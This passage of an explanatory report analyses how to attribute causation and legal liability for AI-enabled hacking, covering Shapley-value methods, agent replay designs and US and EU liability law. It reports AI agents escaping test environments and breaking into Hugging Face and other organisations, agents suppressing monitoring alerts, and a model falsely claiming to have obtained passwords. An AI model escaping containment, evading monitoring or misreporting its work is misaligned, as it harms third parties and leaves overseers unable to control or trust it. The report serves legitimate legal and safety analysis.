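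There are now six possible orders. Each model adds 0.075 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.925 in the one where it comes right after the layer and before the other model, and nothing in the three where it comes after the other model. Each model's Shapley value is (0.075 + 0.075 + 0.925)/6, or about 0.18. The layer adds 0.85 in the four orders where it doesn't come first and nothing in the other two, so its value is 0.85 × 4/6, or about 0.57.

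The attack is no more successful than before, but the models' combined share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.36. With ten identical models, each would get about 0.015 and the layer about 0.77.

When a second model is available but never runs, the investigator can leave it out, count it as a part, or treat it as background that would be there in any case. If it is background, the layer would achieve 0.925 without the first model, because the second would take over.

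| Treatment of the second model | First model | Second model | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.5 | None | 0.425 |
| Count it as a part | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Treat it as background | 0 | None | 0.85 |

The last row sums to only 0.85 because the background model could achieve 0.075 with just a shell. All three rows describe the same attack. The first row suits an investigator who wants to know what the parts that ran achieved together. The last row suits a legislator deciding whether to restrict one model while leaving its equivalent on the market.

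Splitting a part into pieces can also change the shares. Suppose the task layer has five functions and losing any one of them would reduce the success rate to 0.075. If the model counts as one part and each function counts as another, the model's value falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 and the functions together get 0.71. A model developer would therefore benefit from listing every function separately, and a toolkit's author from listing them as one product.

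*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying a part never reduces its owner's total share in submodular games, in which a part adds less the more other parts are present. If two rival models could each carry out an attack without a task layer, each would get half. If one developer then supplied a second copy of its model, each of the three models would get a third, and that developer's total would rise to two thirds. In the Incalmo example, the models need the layer, so the game isn't submodular and the copy reduces its owner's share.

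One way to limit the problem is to divide the effect among kinds of parts first, then within each kind. The two identical models would then get 0.25 each, and the layer would keep its 0.425. Someone still has to decide which parts are of the same kind, but that decision is easier to defend than a result that depends on the number of copies.

Redundancy affects degrees of responsibility and the Shapley value differently. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) considers three players, where players 1 and 3 together, or players 2 and 3 together, can determine an outcome. Its adaptation of the degree of responsibility gives each player 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds because of this overlap, which is also why the layer gets a larger share than either of the two models.

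### Trials on known causes

Sharma tested several methods on simulated payment failures with known causes. Sharma started with cases that a payment program handled correctly, then planted faults that made it lose money, such as lost messages, along with harmless faults as distractions. Other cases had no damaging faults, and the program itself caused the failure.

Of the 545 cases, 70 contained two faults that would each have been enough to cause the loss alone. Repairing one fault at a time found the cause in none of those 70, but it found the cause in all the others. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss found the cause in every case, as did using Shapley values.

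One method could change only the program's decisions, and its causal model had no variable for messages. It therefore attributed to the program every loss caused by lost or delayed messages, about $114,000 in total. Similarly, an investigator who varies only the AI model in an attack could never find that a tool was responsible. Sharma's programs followed fixed rules, which made every replay exact, so the perfect scores may not carry over to language models.

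Some evidence also comes from language-model agents. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treated each step in an agent's written instructions as a part and the success rate as the value. Removing one step at a time left many steps tied. Shapley values separated them, and removing the top-ranked steps clearly lowered the success rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes a step in an agent's run and lets the agent continue from there. In a test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the interacting steps and about 0 to the irrelevant one, which together come close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah also points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, which is a reason not to blame whichever tool ran last.

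The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so ten tools give 1,024, and an agent that behaves randomly needs several runs of each. Most methods therefore test a sample of the combinations.

### AgentSHAP and changes in the response

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools. The program records the agent's response to a request with all its tools available, then repeats the request with different subsets of them. The value of a subset is how close in meaning the agent's new response is to the original. If the agent's answer to an arithmetic problem changes greatly whenever the calculator is missing, the calculator gets a high score.

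Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and eight simple tools, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and an alarm. When four irrelevant tools were available, the expected tool scored an average of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests. In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced similarity to the original response by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores were themselves calculated from the same kind of similarity.

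How much an agent's response changes when a tool is removed does not measure the harm the tool contributed. Suppose an agent copies a database and reports success. Without one of its tools, it might copy the same database another way and describe the work quite differently, so the tool would get a high score although the victim's loss was the same. An agent without its password cracker might falsely report that it had obtained the passwords. The text would hardly change, so the tool that made the real theft possible would get a low score. Claude made false claims of this kind in the 2025 spying campaign.

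AgentSHAP also keeps the model fixed, so it can divide credit among tools but not between the tools and the model. Horovicz acknowledges that the method does not measure how tools work together or the order in which the agent calls them, and that it analyses single requests instead of long tasks.

An investigator could keep the method and replace similarity with a count of machines that the agent demonstrably took over, but this would take a lot of computing time. AgentSHAP needs about 130 runs for eight tools, even when it tests only about half of the possible combinations. If each run were an attack lasting up to 75 minutes, the limit in the Incalmo experiment, doing the runs one after another could take almost a week, with only one attempt per combination.

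### HANSARD and the remainder

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm caused by several agents working together. It describes the risk of "attribution laundering", in which the agents spread a harmful act among interchangeable members until none of them is a but-for cause. HANSARD is a design, not yet built, for recording such systems and investigating them afterwards.

Under the design, recorders outside the agents' control log every call to a model or tool, every message between agents, every change to memory and every delegated task. After an incident, investigators replay the run from the logged settings and tool responses, leaving out one or more agents. Let v(S) be how much the probability of harm falls when they leave out all the agents in S. The synergy residual is

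ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)] / v(all agents).

If A and B in the parallel case are separate agents, leaving out only one has no effect and leaving out both prevents the break-in, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. Neither agent alone accounts for any of the harm. If the attack had needed both agents, leaving out either one would have prevented it, and ρ would be (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1.

The residual therefore shows the redundancy that the but-for test misses. But Sardianos and colleagues call it "a comparison, not a decomposition", and caution that 1 − ρ is not the share of harm due to individuals. They divide the harm using Shapley values and report the residual alongside them.

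They acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves when some agents are redundant and others are indispensable. The Incalmo example with two identical models suggests that it can be misleading. If the two models and the layer count as three agents, leaving out either model has no effect, leaving out the layer lowers the success rate by 0.85, and leaving out all three lowers it by 0.925. The residual is then only 0.075/0.925, or about 0.08, although the models are perfect substitutes. If the investigator counts only the models as agents and keeps the layer fixed, the residual is 1.

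HANSARD also uses the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition. In the standby case, leaving out A would cause B to step in, so investigators would hold B's inaction fixed during the replay and find that A was a cause. The design leaves out Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because the 2015 definition never changes other variables from their actual values, so there are no changes for k to count. Alechina and colleagues' version would avoid this problem because it also counts variables held fixed.

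Replay is the weakest part of the proposal. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so investigators may not be able to run the model that caused the harm. The logged tool responses may also be of little use if the agents send commands that were not in the original run. Sardianos and colleagues would make no claim about causation when a valid replay is impossible, and would require matching records from independent organisations before anyone names a responsible party.

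The deployer also has to install the recorders before anything goes wrong. Like the shared identifiers described earlier, the recorders would therefore be most useful when nobody ordered the attack.

### Which method answers which question

| Method | Question | What the investigator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Would the harm have happened without this part? | What would have replaced the part |
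| NESS test | Did a set of actual conditions that was enough for the harm need this part? | A definition of "enough" |
| Halpern-Pearl definition | Does the harm depend on this part once certain other facts are held fixed? | The variables and how they affect one another |
| Degree of responsibility | How much else would have to change before the harm depended on this part? | The same variables, and which changes to allow |
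| Probability of necessity | Given that the harm happened with this part, how likely is it that it would not have happened without it? | Success rates with and without the part, and evidence that the comparison is fair |
| Shapley value | How much does this part add on average, over every order of assembly? | A list of parts and the result for each combination |
| AgentSHAP | How much does this tool affect the agent's response? | An agent that can repeat the request with fewer tools |
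| HANSARD's residual | How does the effect of removing all the agents compare with the sum of removing each one? | A list of agents and logs good enough to replay the run |

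## Deciding whether the model developer is legally liable

Suppose one of the 12 companies the imaginary amateur broke into is a small accountancy firm. He locked its files, and the firm lost a month of work. The amateur probably can't pay for the damage, so the firm sues the developer of the commercial model he used.

In the United States, the firm's most likely claim is negligence. It has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, that the harm falls within the scope of the developer's liability, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. State courts make most of this law, so it varies by state. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which many courts follow, though they don't have to.

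### Duty and breach

Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes others reasonable care. The firm would argue that selling access to a model capable of hacking creates such a risk. The developer would reply that it merely failed to stop a stranger, and that people generally have no duty to stop strangers.

Courts make exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI on a comparable theory, arguing that a warning to police about a user could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. A developer that hosts its model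 is also more involved than a stranger, because its servers answer each of the attacker's requests. If the developer of an open-weight model does nothing after release, a claim against it has to concern the release itself.

Under a common test of carelessness, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L), or B < P × L. Only the harm that the precaution would have prevented counts. If the developer had cut the amateur off, the amateur could have switched to an open-weight model and breached seven companies instead of 12, so the benefit is five fewer break-ins. The burden includes the disruption to honest users whose requests the safeguards also block, as happened to Hugging Face.

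The tools' public availability strengthens the case for holding the developer liable. Since anyone can download a scanner or a password cracker, the developer should expect a would-be attacker to already have the tools they need besides the model.

A breach is harder to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him, partly because he had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Holding OpenAI liable merely for running a system that can make mistakes would have amounted to strict liability.

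Sometimes the event itself is evidence of carelessness. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar "malfunction doctrine" for negligence. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

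Comparing the model to a human contractor would help most when nobody ordered the attack. The comparison would be open to dispute in the 2025 spying campaign, because a human contractor who was deceived as Claude was might not have committed a crime.

### Would another model have served?

The accountancy firm must next show that the break-in would probably not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. This hypothetical removes only the carelessness, so it includes the model if a careful developer would still have sold it.

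A harm can have many but-for causes, and the law does not require the developer's carelessness to be the only one. The developer therefore has no defence on causation just because public tools contributed much to the harm.

The argument that the attacker would have used another model is much stronger. If the seven companies he would still have breached are all among the actual 12, better safeguards would have saved only five of the 12 victims, or 42%. Nothing distinguishes the accountancy firm from the other victims, so it can't meet the "more likely than not" standard. None of the other victims can meet it either, even though the developer's carelessness led to five break-ins.

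The firm's expert could instead treat each outcome as pure chance and use the open-weight model's failure rate of 82.5% (33 out of 40), in which case the firm would win on this point. Neither figure is likely to be exactly right, so evidence about this particular break-in would be better, such as logs of the model finding a flaw that no open-weight model of the time could find.

A claimant can also describe the harm in a way that anticipates the defence that the user could have caused it without the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a suit by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her. She alleges that the model let him produce them faster and in greater volume than he could have without it.

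The law treats a second model that ran differently from one that was only available. When two models attack in parallel and either would have been enough to cause the harm, section 27 of the Restatement treats each as a factual cause, much as the NESS test does. The New Hampshire case *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932) gives some guidance for when the second model was only available. A boy falling from a bridge grabbed a bare wire and was electrocuted. The court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the power company owed much less for his lost future earnings.

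By that reasoning, a developer might owe less if the attacker's harness would automatically have called another model. But the boy in that case was already falling, so a court would probably want evidence that the amateur would have switched models. It might also be reluctant to let one careless developer escape liability by pointing to another.

### When the attacker's crime relieves the developer

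A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier party of liability. The developer would say that the amateur's crime was such an act.

Under section 19 of the Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives someone else an opportunity to do wrong. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's foot, because the risk of a broken toe isn't what made handing over the gun careless. Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act, including a crime, also helped cause the harm.

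Whether the amateur's crime relieves the developer of liability therefore depends on what the developer did wrong. The crime is no defence if the developer ignored clear signs that an account was attacking companies, because the risk of hacking is what made its conduct careless. But if its only fault was releasing a model that gave wrong drug doses, it would not be liable for a break-in committed with the same model.

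Some courts still use older tests that depend on whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer that has published safety policies and threat reports about hacking would find it hard to call hacking unforeseeable. In the litigation over the 2017 Equifax breach, a federal court rejected the company's argument that the hackers' crime broke the chain of causation, because Equifax had reason to expect such an attack. However, Equifax was holding the claimants' own data, whereas an AI developer has usually never dealt with the attacker's victims.

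Whether the developer is liable can also depend on how specifically the court describes the risk. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that neither a developer nor a user can predict the exact steps an agent will choose. If the law required them to foresee those steps, liability would almost never arise. Lior has argued that foreseeing the general class of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault among the parties. To do that, he would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

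### Losses the law may not compensate

The accountancy firm could win every point so far and still recover little, because the general duty of care covers physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. Courts are much more reluctant to make one stranger compensate another for purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost when residents moved away.

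A month of lost work looks like the same kind of loss. The firm could argue that locking its files damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. A hospital patient injured because an attack shut down equipment would have a much easier claim. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would matter a great deal for cyberattack victims, most of whom lose money or data rather than suffer physical injury.

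### Models as products

A claimant can also sue under product liability law, which can make a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller took reasonable care. In most states, bystanders can sue as well as buyers. But American courts developed these rules for physical goods, and they have usually refused to treat ideas and information as products, even when a book contains dangerous mistakes.

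The leading ruling on AI is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the chatbot app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google for allegedly supplying the underlying model as a component. She did not decide whether the product was defective, and the parties later agreed to settle.

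A hacking claim may fit the ruling better than a chatbot claim does, because the accountancy firm is complaining about commands that the model wrote and a harness carried out, rather than about an idea it read. The component claim also matters because a model usually reaches an attacker through other software. A component's supplier is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that took no part in building an attacker's harness would normally face only the first kind of claim.

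A design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. For a model, the alternative might be training it to refuse more requests for attacks or adding a filter that blocks them. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman explains that a court will weigh the alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product. A filter that stops amateur attackers may also stop security staff from testing their own networks. The claimant might do better to propose checking the identity of users who want advanced hacking help, because that would preserve more of the model's usefulness.

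Claimants often plead both strict liability and negligence. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists both among the claims of Adam Raine's parents, who allege that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. When the alleged fault is in the design, the two theories can be similar, because both depend on what a sensible designer would have changed.

Ramakrishnan notes that product liability may also not cover open-source releases or models that a company uses only internally. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI was testing the models itself, so Hugging Face would struggle to argue that a product on the market had harmed it.

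### Proposals for strict liability

Some scholars want developers to pay for certain harms without proof of a defect or carelessness, an approach called strict liability. Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have defended it for advanced AI, and Weil would add punitive damages. One legal basis is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

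The case for the rule is that a claimant would no longer have to identify a missing precaution inside a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. The developer would also have to consider whether to build a dangerous model at all, whereas courts applying negligence law mostly examine how carefully the developer built it.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because some of a model's benefits go to people other than its developer. Suppose a model prevents $100 million of harm by finding flaws in public software, causes $30 million of harm through misuse, and earns its developer $20 million. Society gains from the model, but a developer who had to pay for all the misuse would lose $10 million and might withhold it. Under negligence law, a court can count the wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. This argument is weaker for break-ins during testing, because the developer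 could prevent them with better containment and still release the model.

Even under strict liability, the accountancy firm would have to prove that the model caused the harm, so the developer could still argue that the amateur would have used an open-weight model instead.

Politicians are also debating whether to narrow liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" that he said AI laboratories were seeking (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

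### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, while American courts are still working out whether it is one. The directive's recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantially modified product can count as a new one. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

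Liability is strict, but the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and any relevant cybersecurity requirements.

Several presumptions make the claimant's task easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

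- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must also presume causation. In technically complex cases, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the disputed point is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

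The rule on third parties also favours claimants, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The developer of a defective model could not reduce a victim's compensation by blaming the attacker, though it might later try to recover money from him.

This rule applies only once the claimant has established that a defect in the model helped cause the damage. The defect is obvious when a criminal exploits a hole in a smart lock, but when a criminal uses a working model to attack someone else's lock, the victim has to argue that a safe model would have refused. The Directive's recitals on foreseeable misuse concern people such as machine operators who lose concentration, and it is unclear whether courts will treat deliberate hacking in the same way. The presumption of causation may help a victim, but the developer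 could try to rebut it with evidence that another model would have done the same damage.

The Directive's largest restriction is that only natural persons can claim. The accountancy firm, Hugging Face, and the government agencies and companies in the 2025 spying campaign could not use it. A client of the firm could claim if the attack spread to her home computer and destroyed her family photographs, because the Directive covers the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover the theft of her tax records, so she would have to claim for that under data-protection law.

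Companies that are harmed therefore depend on contracts and each country's ordinary fault rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When models under test break into other systems

The 2026 disclosures raise the question of whether a developer is liable when there is no attacker to share the blame. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Tucker reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a test in which one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

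Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about agents entering their systems. California says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would avoid many of the accountancy firm's problems. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it could not claim that it merely failed to stop a stranger, and no criminal's act came between its conduct and the harm. Whether another model could have done the same thing is almost irrelevant, because nobody else was trying to get the answers to OpenAI's test. Escape is also the risk that a sealed test environment is meant to prevent. Hugging Face might still have trouble recovering purely financial losses, and OpenAI could argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security contributed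 to the harm.

Hugging Face has not sued, however. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), gave this as a reason for bringing his organisation's case in California on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law and engaged in unfair business practices. It is seeking an injunction but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

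LASST has to show that it was itself injured, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as an injury, as long as the organisation did not spend that time preparing to sue.

The case may also test AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't blame the agents. Other defences remain open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the defendant in the accountancy firm's case could still argue that another model would have sufficed. The computer-crime claim also still requires proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly".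 *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges either actual knowledge or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's staff.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The claims are public nuisance, which concerns dangers to the community at large, and unfair competition, based on allegedly misleading statements about safety.

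*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it is a weak defence to negligence, since a whole industry can be careless. The reply could even support the state's argument that the danger was foreseeable.

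California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. If the court counted every user whom OpenAI misled, the total could be far larger. Either way, the money would not compensate Hugging Face.

Other cases go further. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in September. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), filed in November with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI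 to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. These cases have so far produced many allegations but little legal precedent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### Intent under the federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The law works well against people who direct an attack, but much less well against a company whose agent broke in without being asked to.

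Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but whether the law can treat an agent like an employee is the point in dispute. An employee has a mind, and the law can sometimes attribute what the employee knows to the employer. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's apparent intention would be hard to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law.

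Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know this could happen. This is a good argument for negligence, and perhaps for recklessness, but it is less convincing under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems differs from knowing about a particular break-in. A haulage company knows that some of its drivers will speed, but that does not make it a knowing participant in each offence. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against reckless testing. But recklessness in the CFAA applies only to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

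FBI Director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA, but the same problem with intent arises, and the Act excludes claims for negligent software design.

### The Federal Trade Commission and state reporting laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising secure tests and then failing to secure them, without proving hacking. The agency has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that it sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding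 AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its basic ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it could obtain an order that makes later violations expensive.

State AI laws set very high thresholds for reporting incidents, so regulators may not hear about a break-in. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but also covers only very serious incidents.

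The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. It could qualify under SB 53 only through a provision on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Boone mentions OpenAI's later disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which seems closer to what this provision covers.

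Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from voluntary disclosure, and litigation may discourage it. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or reveal new risks, and he concludes that regulators need the power to check for themselves. LASST drew much of its account of the break-in from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report that METR, a research nonprofit, published the same day.

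## Deciding whether a tool's author or host is legally liable

The accountancy firm could also sue the people who wrote the scanner and the password cracker, or the website where the amateur downloaded them. Most of them would have a strong defence, because they offered the same software to everyone and had never heard of the amateur. The defence is weaker for an author who built a program for criminals, or who knew of a particular attack and helped anyway.

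### Four kinds of tool

Some tools fit wrongdoing much more closely than others. The table runs from the least specialised to the most.

| Kind of tool | Example | What the author probably knows | What the author can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General utility | A library that automates WhatsApp | A few of its many users are criminals | Almost nothing once someone has a copy |
| Security-testing tool | A network scanner or password cracker | Attackers use it as well as defenders | Almost nothing, unless copies need a licence |
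| Connector | An MCP server that lets a model run a scanner | A model will choose the commands | Every request, if the author runs the server; otherwise only the default limits |
| Offensive agent framework | PentAGI | It can do much of the work of an attack, even for someone with little skill | Default limits, which users can remove, but usually not the choice of model |

The table has no column for intent because it can seldom be inferred from the kind of tool. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used TruffleHog, an open-source program, to search them for passwords and keys. The criminal got into most of their confirmed victims' systems through this search and a second source of stolen logins. Companies use TruffleHog to find their own leaked keys before a thief does. The program may well have been a but-for cause of some break-ins, but nothing suggests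 that its authors wanted them.

Offensive agent frameworks also have lawful uses, since security staff can run them against their own networks. But in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that they are a new kind of tool because their behaviour is unpredictable, their effects aren't confined to a known target, and their users need little training. Older tools usually had only one of these properties. For example, a fuzzer's discoveries are unpredictable, but it only produces a list of flaws. Metasploit, a popular testing program, made exploits easy to obtain, but it contains a fixed set of them and a person picks the target.

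A framework can also become more dangerous after its author has stopped working on it. Happe and Cito's own harness, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful when newer models replaced the old ones. Happe and colleagues imagine an author who builds in the best available safeguards and a user who then switches to a model that can get around them. They think it would be wrong to blame the author in hindsight if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. That is fair, but the argument gets weaker each year, because an author who publishes a framework today should expect better models, even if the exact way around a safeguard is unforeseeable.

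### Criminal rules on tools

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to criminalise making and supplying certain hacking tools, though they can opt out of parts of it. It covers a program only if the program was designed or adapted primarily to commit an offence such as illegal access, and the supplier intends it to be used for such an offence. The article expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

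The treaty's drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They thought a rule limited to programs made exclusively for crime would be too hard to enforce, while a rule covering every program criminals might use would apply to too many lawful products.

Britain's rule is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act applies to "any article", whatever its maker designed it for. It is an offence to make or supply an article intending that someone use it for hacking, or to supply one merely believing that it is likely to be used that way. Obtaining an article to use for hacking, or to supply for that purpose, is also an offence. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added the section, give a maximum sentence of two years.

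The word "likely" creates a problem for anyone who publishes a tool. Suppose 1,000 people download a framework and 1% of them are criminals. Any given copy will probably go to an honest user, but at least one criminal will almost certainly get the program. The author is safe if "article" means a single copy, but may not be if it means the program as a whole. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance reduces this risk, though guidance is easier to change than a statute. It directs prosecutors to consider whether a program has wide legitimate use and whether its author developed it solely for crime.

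Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare certain computer offences by supplying a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security specialists feared that it would outlaw their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed several complaints about the section, explaining that it covers a program only if the developer wrote or modified it with criminal use in mind. Being suitable for crime is not enough, and the criminal purpose must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising.

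A researcher might publish an agent framework for professional testers and later read that criminals are using it. Under Article 6 and the German rule, the researcher is probably not liable, because the framework's original purpose was lawful and the researcher doesn't want anyone to misuse it. Under the British rule, the researcher's belief about future users could matter even if the purpose never changed. If the researcher had advertised the framework as a way to rob companies, all three rules could apply.

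### Taylor Huddleston and Roman Storm

The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, so prosecutors may charge a tool's author with aiding and abetting the people who used it. Prosecutors must prove that the author did something to help and intended the crime to succeed.

Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Support staff use such programs to fix colleagues' machines, but NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly turn on a webcam. IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* reports that he promoted it on a hacking forum and charged $25. He also ran a licensing service, Net Seal, and used it to help another man distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers with it.

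Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2018) reports that he was sentenced to 33 months in prison and that NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect more than 100,000 computers. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether selling a dual-use program on a hacking forum is enough to prove intent. His work for a particular malware seller would probably have been stronger evidence of intent than anything in NanoCore's code.

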